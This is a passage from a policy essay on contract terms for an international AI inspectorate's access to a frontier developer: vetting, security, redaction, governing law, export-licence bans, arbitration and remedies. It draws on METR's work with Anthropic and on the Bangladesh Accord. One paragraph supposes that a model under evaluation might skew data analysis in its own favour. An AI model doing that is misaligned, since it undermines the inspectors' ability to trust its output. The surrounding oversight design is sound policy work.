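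A right to reject whole nationalities is harder to defend. The developer may have a legal problem, because whether it needs an export licence can depend on an inspector's citizenship. In that case, it should have to name the rule, and the inspector should lose access only to the material the rule covers. A Chinese inspector who cannot read training code in Texas might still be able to test a released model in London. If the developer simply distrusts a country, it can use its limited number of rejections. The inspectorate should publish how many rejections the developer used and the nationalities involved.

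Employing inspectors directly lowers their legal risk in the United States and also protects the inspectorate's reputation for independence. The UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s borrowed many of its inspectors from governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission to spy on Iraq, and the Security Council replaced it by the end of that year with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. The Geneva inspectorate should also bar its staff from joining an intelligence service or a rival developer for some time after they leave.

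### Equipment, weights and secrets

METR's team works on Anthropic's computers, which makes leaks less likely. But a company can usually see which files people open on its machines and guess from that what inspectors suspect. The contract should let only a small security team see the records of which files inspectors open, and forbid that team to share them with the staff under inspection. Inspectors should keep their own notes off the company's machines.

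Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, which the evaluators used mostly to analyse data. This saves a lot of time, but a model under investigation might make mistakes in its own favour. Inspectors should repeat any important analysis by hand or with an openly available model that runs on the developer's machines, so that the data stays there. Solaiman points out that reproducing a test may require access to the weights. Inspectors can have that access on an isolated computer in the developer's building.

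The inspectorate would need strict security practices of its own. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames for unreleased models. Only people working on an evaluation can see the model's output. New staff practise answering awkward questions, partly because denying that METR has access to one model can reveal which others it has. Even so, METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems that year. In March thieves stole a key for using public models, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An inspectorate holding several companies' secrets would attract more capable attackers.

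### Reports, redactions and member states

The developer should have one chance, with a deadline, to correct factual errors and ask for redactions. If it also decides which redactions are valid, as Anthropic does, it has a strong incentive to interpret the categories broadly. If the inspectorate decides, the developer has to trust people who may not recognise a trade secret. The independent reader could settle disagreements, since they will have already seen the evidence.

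The list of categories should be short and closed. It might cover training methods and architecture, unfixed security flaws, personal and customer data, and instructions for attacks or weapons. It should not include whatever "could accelerate other AI developers", the phrase Anthropic used for its November redactions, because almost any good evidence about the pace of research would fit that description. Embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits should not be grounds for redaction either.

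Redaction can also mislead readers when every published sentence is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The access terms should therefore require the inspectorate to replace each redaction with a description or a range, and the independent reader to confirm that the public version leaves the same impression as the full one.

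Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Sharing them with the body's twenty member governments would be riskier for the company, because several may have AI companies they want to help, and all have parliaments that can question ministers about what the reports say. A developer that would not show the evidence to a British committee is unlikely to show it to all these governments.

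The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets the agency give its governing board specific information about a state's nuclear work, but only as much as the agency needs to do its job. The AI inspectorate needs a stricter rule because its board would represent competitors' governments. Every member should receive the same summary at the same time. None should receive the evidence, so that ministers cannot leak it and parliaments cannot demand it from ministries.

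There should be one exception. If inspectors find an immediate danger to life, such as a model that is helping someone prepare an attack, they should warn the governments that can act, including the United States, and share only what those governments need to know. The inspectors should tell the developer about the warning at the same time, unless that would increase the danger.

### Money, competitors and duration

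Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an embedded evaluator, will be paid. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, even though Anthropic argues that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool.

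The inspectorate can avoid most of this because its members would pay for its staff and travel. The developer should supply only desks, computers and computing time, in amounts that the contract fixes in advance. Otherwise the developer could reward a friendly team with more computing time or give a critical one too little.

Government funding may lead developers to suspect that the inspectorate favors companies from its member states. If France were a member and Mistral also signed, the American developer would want to know that Mistral faced the same questions. METR has shown that one evaluator can work with direct competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The inspectorate should offer every developer the same contract, publish any differences and assign a separate team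 to each firm. It should not accept another auditor's report in place of a visit. Some developers may offer such a report, since six American companies have agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

A fixed term with a long notice period would partly answer Gyges's complaint about revocable authority. Each report also needs an expiry date, because a new model can make the report's conclusions wrong within days. The agreement should also cover what happens if American law changes. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators third among the five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November. If Congress adopted that principle, the developer might argue that it no longer needed foreign inspectors,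 so the agreement should state that a new domestic evaluator does not end it.

### Wording that gives little access

Some clauses sound generous and oblige the developer to do very little.

| Clause | What the developer could still do | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable access to frontier models" | Offer the same service that customers buy | Name the models, including internal ones, and the tests |
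| "Unlimited visits, on dates to be agreed" | Never agree a date | A fixed number of visits that need notice but no consent |
| "Interviews with relevant staff" | Choose the staff and send a manager along | Inspectors choose, and interviews are private |
| "Freedom to publish, subject to confidentiality" | Call everything confidential | A closed list of redactions and an outside referee |
| "Access subject to operational needs" | Plead a busy training run every time | One postponement a year, of no more than five days |

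### A term sheet for the invented case

All the numbers below are illustrative. They are a starting point for negotiation, and no existing agreement contains them.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Parties | The inspectorate, the Delaware parent, and the companies that own the Texas data centres and the London office |
| Claims | 6 numbered claims, with 20% of inspectors' time for their own questions |
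| Inspectors | 7 at a time, with 3 based in the London office and 4 visiting Texas, from a list of 15 |
| Rejections | 14 days to reject a name, and no more than 3 names in all |
| Texas visits | 4 a year, of 5 days each, with 10 days' notice |
| Short-notice visits | 2 a year in Texas, of 2 days each, with 48 hours' notice |
| Unreleased models | Access 15 working days before release, once the US letter of no objection covers it |
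| Questions and records | Answers within 5 working days, daily hashes of logs, and logs kept for 2 years |
| Weights and code | Stay on the developer's machines |
| Export licences | The developer applies, and tells inspectors what it cannot show them meanwhile |
| Redaction | 10 working days for the developer's requests, then 5 for the independent reader to decide |
| Publication | No later than 20 working days after the developer receives the draft |
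| Member states | The same summary to all 20, two working days before publication, and urgent warnings within 24 hours |
| Costs | Members pay for staff and travel, and the developer provides space and a fixed amount of computing time |
| Duration | 3 years, with 12 months' notice to leave, and reports that expire after 6 months or at the next major release |

The number of claims depends on the number of inspectors. If each of the three in London works 220 days a year, they provide 660 working days, and the Texas visits add 96. After setting aside a fifth for open questions, the team has about 100 days for each of the six claims. METR's staff spent roughly 140 working days at Anthropic on one large question and a review of one section of a risk report. If a developer offered the same seven inspectors thirty claims to check, it would look more open, but the inspectors would have only 20 days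 for each.

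## Choosing the governing law

The suggested access terms let inspectors test a new model 15 working days before its release. Suppose the Delaware developer lets fifty customers try a model in March and puts it on general sale in May. The inspectorate might count from March and the developer from May. If the contract does not define "release", which date applies depends partly on the contract's governing law, the legal rules that a court or tribunal uses to interpret an agreement and judge any breach.

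### What the choice settles

The UNIDROIT Principles, which an intergovernmental institute publishes for international commercial contracts, are the best-known contract rules that belong to no country. They normally apply because the parties choose them. Under UNIDROIT (2016), a tribunal looks first for what both sides intended, and can consider their negotiations and later conduct. If one side supplied unclear wording, the tribunal should prefer the reading less favorable to that side. That side would usually be the inspectorate, since it should be offering every developer the same contract. A New York judge would start from the text, and would normally ignore the negotiations if the text seemed clear.

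Governing law also determines whether a promise is binding. In New York, a promise generally binds only if it is given in return for something, which lawyers call consideration. A developer that promised access without getting anything in return could later argue that it had no obligation to provide it. The inspectorate's promise to keep secrets should count as consideration, but the contract should state that the developer gives access in exchange for it. Swiss law and the UNIDROIT Principles require only that the parties agree.

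The rules on damages matter most after a leak. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a party in breach owes full compensation for foreseeable harm, including lost profits. The standard terms of the UN Development Programme bar a tribunal from awarding "indirect or consequential losses" unless the contract provides otherwise. Most of the harm from a leaked training method would be sales lost to competitors over several years, which a tribunal might well consider indirect. If the inspectorate copies the UN wording, the developer should strike out the exclusion of indirect losses.

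### Law that applies whatever the contract says

Choosing a governing law does not exempt the parties from criminal law or export rules, which lawyers call mandatory because nobody can set them aside by agreement. The official comments on the UNIDROIT Principles, in Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*, give licensing requirements as an example of mandatory rules. An engineer in Texas who shows inspectors code without a necessary licence commits an offence, even if Swiss law governs the contract. Likewise, the Swiss ban on gathering evidence for foreign bodies applies to interviews in Zurich, even if the contract is under New York law.

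Judges must apply the mandatory law of their own country. According to Unilex, arbitrators may apply a country's mandatory rules but have no general duty to, and should give most weight to the rules of countries where the winner is likely to enforce the award. Most of the developer's assets are in the United States, so arbitrators would have a practical reason to respect American export law. If the developer obeys its government, the governing law determines the consequences, including whether the developer has broken the contract and who pays for the wasted visit.

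### Six possible choices

In *Third report on the settlement of disputes*, Reinisch (2025) expects most contracts between international organisations and private parties to name a national law, general principles of contract law or the UNIDROIT Principles. The verification body could also propose its own rules, or the two sides could leave the governing law unstated.

| Governing law | Who gains | What gap it leaves |
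|---|---|---|
| The developer's home law | The developer, whose lawyers know it | The same words may mean something else in another developer's contract |
| The seat state's law, here Swiss | The inspectorate, slightly | Switzerland can change it, and may be a member |
| A neutral national law, such as Singapore's | Both, because courts have already answered many questions | Neither side's usual lawyers know it |
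| The UNIDROIT Principles | Both, because neither controls the text | Fewer past rulings, and nothing on claims such as defamation |
| The inspectorate's own rules | The inspectorate | Probably very little on damages, and members can amend them |
| None named | Whichever side can better afford a long dispute | Nobody knows the rules until a tribunal picks them |

International bodies often avoid national law in their contracts to keep any one state from controlling them, which is also why they seek immunity. The International Law Commission's *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (2024) collects organisations' replies about their contracts. The UN's lawyers wrote that the UN's standard contract "is governed by its own terms and not by any national law", which they connected to the UN's immunities. Arbitrators fill any gaps in the contract with general principles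 of international commercial law. The OPCW and the World Intellectual Property Organization use the same principles.

Other organisations accept national law more readily. WHO, also in Geneva, uses Swiss law for anything its supply contracts do not cover. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, in The Hague, has often chosen New York law, and the Common Fund for Commodities uses Dutch law. Choosing a national law does not by itself waive immunity, so the inspectorate could accept one without opening itself to lawsuits.

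Equal treatment is a good reason for the verification body to hesitate before accepting each developer's home law. If it signed with developers in Delaware, Paris and Hangzhou under their own laws, identical clauses could impose different obligations, and each developer would suspect that its competitors had easier contracts.

"General principles" alone would be a poor choice of governing law. Unilex reports that such phrases have been criticized for their "extreme vagueness" and recommends the UNIDROIT Principles instead because they are a definite text. It advises parties who choose the Principles to choose arbitration too, because national courts usually treat the Principles as extra contract terms and still look for a national law to govern the whole contract. Parties can also name a national law to fill any gaps in the Principles.

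The Institut de Droit International's *Contracts Concluded by International Organizations with Private Persons* (1977) expressly allows such combinations. The Institut is a private association of international lawyers, and its Oslo resolution is not binding, but it deals with exactly this kind of contract. It urges the parties to state where their governing law comes from. If they do not, the tribunal should look for their unspoken intention and then use objective criteria.

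Failing to name a governing law could hurt the inspectorate more than it expects. The agreement has links to Delaware, Texas, London and Geneva, and a tribunal would have to choose between their laws. One common test, which Swiss law uses, points to the home law of the party whose performance gives the contract its character. That party is probably the developer, since it provides the access, so the developer's home law could end up governing the agreement.

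### Rules that one side can change

A company's lawyers will resist the inspectorate's own rules more strongly than any other choice of governing law. When an organisation's law governs a contract, the Institut de Droit International takes that law to include the founding treaty, the organisation's other rules and its established practice. A company would struggle to look up the practice, and the twenty governments could amend the treaty and the other rules without asking the company.

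Under the United Nations' *General Conditions of Contract* (2012) for services, only a signed amendment can change the contract, but the UN may disclose a contractor's confidential information as far as General Assembly resolutions or regulations require. Member states could therefore vote for wider disclosure without amending the contract. If an AI developer accepted a similar clause, the verification body's member governments might later vote to give themselves the evidence collected when it was inspected.

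The simplest remedy is to attach the rules to the contract as they stood on the day of signing. The Institut de Droit International approves of freezing domestic law in this way, and the same technique works for an organisation's rules. However, a complete freeze would harm the inspections, since a test written in 2027 may be useless on a model from 2029. The other remedy is to let the developer leave the contract if the rules change, but then even a correction to a form would allow it to leave.

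The two remedies work better together. The agreement could freeze the rules on confidentiality, redaction and liability for its three-year term, and let the inspectorate update its testing methods on 60 days' notice. The developer could leave early only if an update covered systems outside the agreed list or added substantially to its costs. This would meet the Institut's request that a contract spell out the consequences if the organisation can alter, suspend or end it. If the parties choose a national law, they can freeze that too, but this would not stop Congress from changing export rules.

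### A forbidden visit under three laws

Suppose inspectors have given ten days' notice of a visit to Texas to read a developer's training code and test logs. Four days before the visit, the Commerce Department sends the developer a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person sees either. The developer applies at once but gets no answer in time, and the visit is cancelled. The inspectorate has spent $40,000 on travel and preparation, and the contract has no clause on government bans.

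A tribunal is unlikely to order the developer to let inspectors in. The UNIDROIT Principles, for example, do not allow a party to be forced to do something legally impossible. The two sides would argue over the $40,000 and whether the developer had breached the contract.

New York law could be the harshest on the developer. In the leading case, *Kel Kim* (1987), a tenant running a roller-skating rink could not get the liability insurance that its lease required. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Defenses of impossibility of performance and frustration of purpose* explains that the court refused to excuse the tenant because the tenant could have foreseen the problem and guarded against it. Steptoe's *New York Contracts and the Corona Crisis* quotes a commentator's view that government action may be a defence if it was unforeseen. After the well-publicised letter to Anthropic in June 2026, an American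 developer would struggle to argue that another such letter was unforeseeable.

The developer could still argue that it should be excused because the letter actually prevented the visit. Law360's *2 Key NY Law Considerations For COVID-19 Contract Disputes* describes an older case in which a tenant relied on an executive order that had already been in force for almost six months. The tenant lost at that stage, but the appeal court added that the tenant would owe nothing further if the government had in fact made it leave. A judge who followed this reasoning might excuse the developer.

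Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, a party that does not perform owes damages unless it proves that it was not at fault, and its duty lapses if performance becomes impossible for reasons it is not responsible for. The developer applied for a licence as soon as it learned it needed one, so it would probably not owe damages. The inspectorate could reply that the developer was at fault earlier, when it promised visits without mentioning a risk it knew about. If the ban ended within a few weeks, a Swiss tribunal would probably treat the visit as postponed.

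Under the UNIDROIT Principles, when a state requires permission and only one party has its place of business there, that party (here, the developer) must apply without undue delay, pay the costs and report the result. If permission has been neither granted nor refused within a reasonable time, either party may end the contract, unless the permission affects only some terms and it is reasonable to keep the rest. The London inspections could continue under that exception.

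To avoid paying damages, the developer would have to show that the ban was beyond its control, and that it could not reasonably have been expected to take the ban into account when signing or to overcome it afterwards. This raises the same difficulty as in New York. If the ban is temporary, the excuse lasts only for a reasonable period. The developer must also warn the inspectorate promptly, and it owes damages for any loss that a late warning causes. If it waited three days to tell the inspectorate about the letter, and inspectors boarded their flights in the meantime, it would probably have to pay for the flights even if the ban excused its failure to perform.

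On these facts, the developer is probably safest under Swiss law and most exposed under New York law, although a tribunal could reach the same result under all three laws. The parties should not leave such a likely event to a tribunal's view of what was foreseeable.

### What a clause on government prohibition should say

A general force majeure clause, which covers events beyond the parties' control, may not excuse a developer whose government forbids it to perform. Courts in many American states limit such clauses to the events they list, according to Windels Marx's *Excusable Non-Performance Due to COVID-19*, so the clause has to mention government orders. The United Nations conditions list natural disasters, war, revolution, terrorism and similar acts, but not a government ban, so a developer that signed them unchanged would have no clear excuse.

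The same UN conditions require a contractor to obey all laws relevant to its work but forbid it to accept instructions about that work from any outside authority. A contractor can follow both rules if it obeys binding orders and refuses informal requests. An AI developer that had accepted these terms would have been in a difficult position when the White House made its informal request in September 2026. An American firm with defence contracts also cannot comfortably promise a foreign body that it will ignore its own government. The inspectorate should leave out the ban on outside instructions but keep the UN's related rule that a contractor must promptly report any attempt to restrict its work.

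The numbers in these suggested terms are again illustrative.

| Subject | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| What suspends a visit | A law, a licence requirement, a written order, or a written objection from the office named in the US letter of no objection |
| What does not | A phone call, or a ban that the developer asked for |
| Licences | The developer applies within 5 working days of learning that it needs one, and pays the fees |
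| Warning | Within 24 hours, with the text of the order if the law allows |
| What continues | Everything the ban does not cover, and the developer keeps all records for the missed visit |
| Money | The developer pays for cancelled travel, up to $50,000 a visit, and owes no other damages for the ban |
| New date | Within 10 working days of the ban ending |
| Publication | The inspectorate may report that a visit did not happen and what it could not check |
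| Long bans | After 180 days, either side may end the Texas visits and keep the rest of the agreement |

A written objection has no legal force by itself, but a short suspension with a published explanation is better for the inspectorate than a breach. The exception for bans that the developer requested is just as important, because without it a company that expected a bad report might ask a friendly official for a letter and present it as an obstacle. Proving that the developer requested a ban would be hard, so it should have to hand over its correspondence with the government about the visit, except where the law forbids it.

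If an order is secret, the developer may not even be able to admit that it exists. The inspectorate could then publish only that the visit did not happen. Readers would probably guess why, but the developer would not have disclosed the order.

For the rest of the contract in the invented case, it is probably best to apply the agreement's own terms first, then the 2016 UNIDROIT Principles, and Swiss law for whatever neither covers. The developer's lawyers may still insist on New York law because they can predict it better. The inspectorate can accept this if the clause on government bans stays in, since that clause mainly protects the developer from New York law.

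## Settling disputes and dealing with breach

A clause on government bans does not help if the developer refuses a visit for its own reasons, or if an inspector leaks a training method and the inspectorate denies the leak. The inspectorate will probably have immunity from suit in Switzerland and the member states, so the developer may be unable to sue it. The agreement therefore needs its own way of settling disputes, one fast enough to be useful when a model goes on sale in three weeks.

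### The duty to offer another forum

International organisations have long accepted that their immunity should not leave the people they deal with without a remedy. Section 29 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) requires the UN to "make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of disputes over contracts, other private-law disputes, and disputes involving officials who have immunity. In practice the UN offers its contractors arbitration. The convention covers only the UN, so the inspectorate's founders should include the same duty in their own treaty.

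The duty under section 29 is hard to enforce. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed around 10,000 people. The UN refused in 2013 to consider the victims' claims under that section because they would involve a review of political and policy matters. In 2016 an American appeal court held that the UN kept its immunity whether or not it had provided another forum for the claims. A developer should therefore rely on an arbitration clause in its own contract and treat a general promise in the founding treaty as a backup.

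European courts put more pressure on organisations. The leading decision is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), from the European Court of Human Rights. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers who worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt from 1977, through outside firms. When the last of these firms let their contracts expire in 1990, the two men sued the agency, arguing that German law on temporary staff had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity and refused to waive it, and the German courts dismissed the case.

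The judges in Strasbourg unanimously found no breach of the right to a court. They asked whether the programmers had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights". The agency had an independent appeals board, which could have decided whether the two men counted as staff. The men could also have claimed damages from the firms that hired them out. This reading was generous to the agency, since nobody knew whether the board would have heard them. A company with a written contract would have had a clearer way to bring a claim, because the agency's rules provided for arbitration of such contracts.

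The European Court of Human Rights has called the availability of another forum "a material factor" in deciding whether an international body's immunity is acceptable, but it has not made this a condition. In a 2013 case about the Srebrenica massacre, it accepted the UN's immunity even though the victims' relatives had no other forum. The test binds only European states, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Still, a Swiss judge would have good reason to question the immunity of an inspectorate that offered no forum for claims against it.

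Waite and Kennedy had no contract with the agency, and an engineer whom inspectors wrongly accuse of falsifying a safety test would likewise have no contract with the inspectorate. The inspectorate should let such people bring their claims to the same tribunal as the developer, and should cover the cost of bringing any reasonable claim.

### Four places to take a dispute

| Forum | What it does well | Where it falls short |
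|---|---|---|
| National courts | Can make outsiders give evidence, and can enforce their own orders | Immunity in member states, public files, and judges who may defer to the home government |
| Arbitration under UNCITRAL rules | Familiar to company lawyers and easy to adapt | No institution runs the case unless the parties choose one |
| Arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration | Covers immunity expressly and supplies staff to run the case | Usually takes many months |
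| Standing expert panel | Can answer a technical question within days | Poorly suited to questions of law or large claims for damages |

UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, publishes arbitration rules that anyone can use. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, helps parties set up a tribunal and then administers the case. It has no permanent bench of judges.

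Under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Optional Rules for Arbitration between International Organizations and Private Parties*, in force since 1996, an organisation that agrees to arbitrate gives up its immunity from jurisdiction in that dispute, which addresses the developer's main worry. It keeps its immunity from enforcement unless it explicitly waives that too. In 2012 the Court merged these rules with three other sets to form the *PCA Arbitration Rules*, which now come with optional protocols on emergency measures and expedited cases. The Court had administered 54 disputes involving international organisations by April 2023, including disputes with states, according to its *PCA Response to Questionnaire* (2025).

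The 2012 rules are probably the best choice for disputes about law and money. Most early disagreements will be narrower, such as whether a set of logs came from the model that the developer is about to release, or whether a busy training run prevents a visit that week. Three experts could answer such questions long before a tribunal had read the pleadings.

A South Pacific fisheries treaty already uses fast panels. A state that objects to its catch limit must immediately adopt another measure that is "equivalent in effect". A panel then holds a hearing within 30 days of its creation and reports within 45. The objecting state appoints one expert, and the chair of the fisheries commission appoints another. If the two sides cannot agree on a third, the PCA's secretary-general chooses. Doe (2025), in *Novel Hybrid Mechanisms in Public International Law Dispute Resolution*, counts three uses of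 this procedure and considers all of them successful. Doe is the PCA's deputy secretary-general and so has some interest in that conclusion, but the cases support it fairly well.

In the first case, Russia complained that it had no share of the 2013 jack mackerel catch. It claimed 19,944 tonnes based on past catches by a single ship, the *Lafayette*. French inspectors had found no fishing equipment on board in 2010, and Peruvian vessels had transferred more than 31,000 tonnes of fish to it that year. The panel could not establish where the rest of the ship's reported catch came from. It still thought that giving Russia no share was discriminatory. It recommended that Russian vessels fish only if other countries were likely to leave part of the overall limit unused, and Russia complied.

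The AI agreement should copy the rule on equivalent measures. A developer that refuses to show inspectors a set of records would have to propose, within a day, another way to answer the same question, such as repeating the test while inspectors watch. The panel could then compare two concrete proposals, which is easier than judging a refusal on its own.

The fisheries panel only makes recommendations. A developer approaching a release date might ignore a recommendation, so the AI panel's rulings should bind both sides until a tribunal overturns them. Many construction contracts work this way so that building can continue during a dispute.

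### The Bangladesh factory accord

The closest precedent for a private inspection contract with binding arbitration is the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). Global clothing brands and two union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, began signing it three weeks after the Rana Plaza building collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. No government signed it. A committee of three company and three union representatives ran the programme, with a neutral chair from the ILO.

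The factories did not sign either. Each brand promised to make its suppliers admit inspectors and carry out repairs, and to stop buying from any supplier that still refused after a notice and a warning. The committee appointed a chief inspector who could not work for a brand, union or factory at the same time. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Factories, worker representatives and brands received each report within two weeks, and the public received it within six weeks. Each brand paid a share of the costs in proportion to its production, up to $500,000 a year.

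The inspectors had visited more than 1,600 factories by December 2018, according to The Daily Star's *Accord finally hands over safety role to local body*. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Status Inspections Programme* (2023) counts 57,053 inspections between 2014 and June 2023, about 46,000 of them before a local body took over in June 2020. An AI inspectorate would need far fewer visits, but the figures indicate that inspectors can work at a very large scale under a contract between private parties, as long as somebody with buying power insists on it.

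In 2016 the unions accused two brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and of not helping them afford the work. The committee investigated both charges but could not reach a decision. It split evenly on the second, with the three union representatives finding merit in the charge and the three brand representatives finding none. The unions went to arbitration on 8 July and 11 October. They wanted repair costs paid into an escrow account, which neither side controls, and they wanted extra pay for workers who had faced danger, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017).

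Both brands objected that the cases were premature. The accord allowed an "appeal" against a committee decision, and they argued that a deadlock was not a decision. The tribunal rejected this argument in September 2017, partly because a committee with only 21 days to decide could hardly be required to produce a detailed judgment. By then almost fourteen months had passed since the first claim, and the tribunal had decided only that the cases could go ahead.

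The tribunal never ruled on whether the brands had broken the accord. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, two months before the planned hearing. IndustriALL (2018) reported that the brands had paid more than $2.3 million towards factory repairs. The threat of a ruling evidently put some pressure on the brands, which settled after losing on the first point and exchanging evidence. But the cost and delay would put off anyone with a smaller claim, as Doe acknowledges. The 2023 version of the accord requires faster rules designed for labour disputes, with an early hearing to narrow the issues, but nobody had tested them by the time Doe wrote in 2025.

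### How the inspectors lost their independence

The government of Bangladesh was not a party to the accord, but inspectors needed its permission to stay, and a factory owner used this requirement to challenge them. Smart Jeans, a firm in Chittagong, sold mainly to members of a separate scheme run by 28 North American retailers. That scheme's engineers had approved the firm's repairs, but the accord's engineers inspected the same factories and found the work unsatisfactory, so the accord's brands stopped doing business with the firm. Smart Jeans went to the High Court, which in spring 2018 barred the government from extending the inspectors' stay, according to The Daily Star's *Accord's extension now more difficult*.

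Mirdha's *Accord's extension runs into trouble* (2018) reported that the government granted the accord six more months in May, but the court prolonged its order within a week. The dispute ended a year later with a deal between the accord's committee and the factory owners' association. Fair Wear's *Update on RMG Sustainability Council RSC in Bangladesh* (2020) notes that the government endorsed the deal. The inspectors could stay for 281 working days before handing over to a new local council, and until then the owners' association would have a unit inside the accord's office. Clean Clothes Campaign, in *Questions raised after agreement reached on Bangladesh Accord* (2019), worried that workers would be less willing to complain to an office that housed this unit, and that owners and brands might together outvote the unions on the new council.

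The council took over in June 2020 with an 18-member board split equally among owners, brands and unions. Its engineers carried out about 300 inspections a month over the next three years, roughly half the earlier rate, though the pandemic explains part of the fall. The Daily Star reported that the council had no legal power to make brands stop buying from factories that delayed repairs. In 2021 the two union federations announced that they would leave the council because it had dropped brand accountability, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh labour rights orgs express concern over voluntary RSC*.

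The brands' own promises lasted longer. The brands and unions moved them into an international accord, which operates in Bangladesh through the local council. In 2023 they renewed it for three years, with an automatic extension for three more, which International Accord (2023) calls the longest commitment so far. By September 2026 it had a record 300 signatories (Lawler, 2026, *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*). The signatories could keep the contract in force because most of them were outside Bangladesh, beyond the reach of its courts. But the Delaware developer and its data centres are in the United States, so an American court could stop both the visits and the developer's performance of the agreement.

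Smart Jeans also shows where a challenge might come from. A cloud company that lost customers after a critical inspection report could sue, because it has signed nothing that limits its right to do so. The inspectorate should give such companies a quick way to contest findings about them before the expert panel, which could order a correction but not award damages. The companies could still go to court, but a judge might be less willing to halt the inspections if a fair alternative existed.

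A handover clause would help too. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, an earlier understanding with the Bangladeshi government allowed a transfer only to a local body that met agreed standards of readiness. The 2019 deal replaced that condition with a date. If the United States set up its own AI evaluator, the agreement could let the inspectorate hand over particular tests once that evaluator could publish its findings and choose which records to examine.

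### Writing the arbitration clause

The accord's drafters made avoidable mistakes in its arbitration clause. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) complained that the clause needed "a quick review by a lawyer with international arbitration experience". The clause named no seat, and it referred to UNCITRAL's Model Law, which is a template for legislatures, instead of UNCITRAL's arbitration rules. Both brands later called the clause potentially unworkable, although they agreed to use the UNCITRAL rules for those disputes. An AI developer that wanted to delay a case might not agree to that.

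The seat of arbitration is the place whose courts supervise the case and can set the award aside. Hearings can take place elsewhere or by video. A seat in the United States would make it easy for the home government to intervene, and the developer may distrust Geneva because the inspectorate is based there. The Hague is a sensible compromise, and the accord has used it since 2018. If the Netherlands is one of the twenty members and the developer objects, Singapore would work instead.

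The accord's tribunal took 210 days to form after the first claim. The parties to the AI agreement can avoid most of this delay by naming a presiding arbitrator, two other arbitrators and several substitutes when they sign, and paying them a small retainer. They should name the expert panel in the same way. None of these people should work for a developer or a member government. Export rules apply to them as well as to inspectors, so at least one panel member should be legally allowed to read controlled code without a licence.

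In the accord's arbitration, the brands wanted everything kept confidential, while the unions pointed to the public interest in a scheme that protected more than two million workers. The tribunal compromised by publishing basic information and procedural orders but withholding the brands' names. That compromise would not suit the AI agreement, because publicity is one of the few penalties the inspectorate has. The parties should agree in advance that their names, the question in dispute and the outcome will be public, and that hearings and technical evidence will be private.

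Some orders are needed before the final award. The panel's chair should be able to order the developer to preserve logs and a copy of the model as it stood on the day of the refusal. The developer should be able to get an order stopping publication of a listed secret for up to ten days. If the inspectorate also asked for a power to halt releases, the Pentagon would see it as foreign control, and the developer would probably refuse to sign.

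### Why an award of money is not enough

If the losing side ignores an award, the winner can ask a court to enforce it under the New York Convention of 1958, which has more than 170 member countries. The court does not rehear the case and can refuse enforcement only on limited grounds, for example if the arbitrators exceeded their powers, one side could not present its case, or enforcement would violate the country's public policy.

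The United States applies the convention only to awards made in other member countries, and only to relationships that American law considers commercial. The developer might argue that an inspection by a treaty body is not commercial. Both sides should therefore declare in the contract that they consider their relationship commercial for the purpose of enforcing awards. The inspectorate may find this uncomfortable, since it would say the opposite when claiming immunity. The declaration should therefore be limited to that purpose.

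Damages suit the developer's likely claims better than the inspectorate's. If inspectors leak a training method or break equipment, the developer's loss has a monetary value, and the inspectorate's insurance and deposit can cover at least part of it. If the developer turns inspectors away, the inspectorate loses perhaps $40,000 in travel and preparation, and a tribunal would award roughly that amount, which a large AI company would barely notice.

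In Bangladesh, money could still pay for repairs after two years of argument because the factories still needed fire doors. But a missed pre-release inspection can't be made up once the model is on sale. The parties could agree on a larger fixed sum for each inspection a company refuses. New York courts may strike out such a sum as a penalty, but the UNIDROIT Principles, which this contract would use, allow it unless it is grossly excessive. Even so, a company might be willing to pay $10 million to keep inspectors away from a valuable model.

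A tribunal could also order the developer to admit inspectors, and an American judge could in principle enforce the order by holding the company in contempt. This would take months, and the judge would almost certainly refuse if the US government had forbidden the visit.

### Remedies that fit a refused visit

The simplest remedy is a published notice, which needs no court. It should state which visit the developer refused, the developer's reason in its own words, and what the panel decided. The accord's chief inspector could similarly name factories that were slow to make repairs. However, a developer that expects a damaging report may prefer to be known for refusing an inspection.

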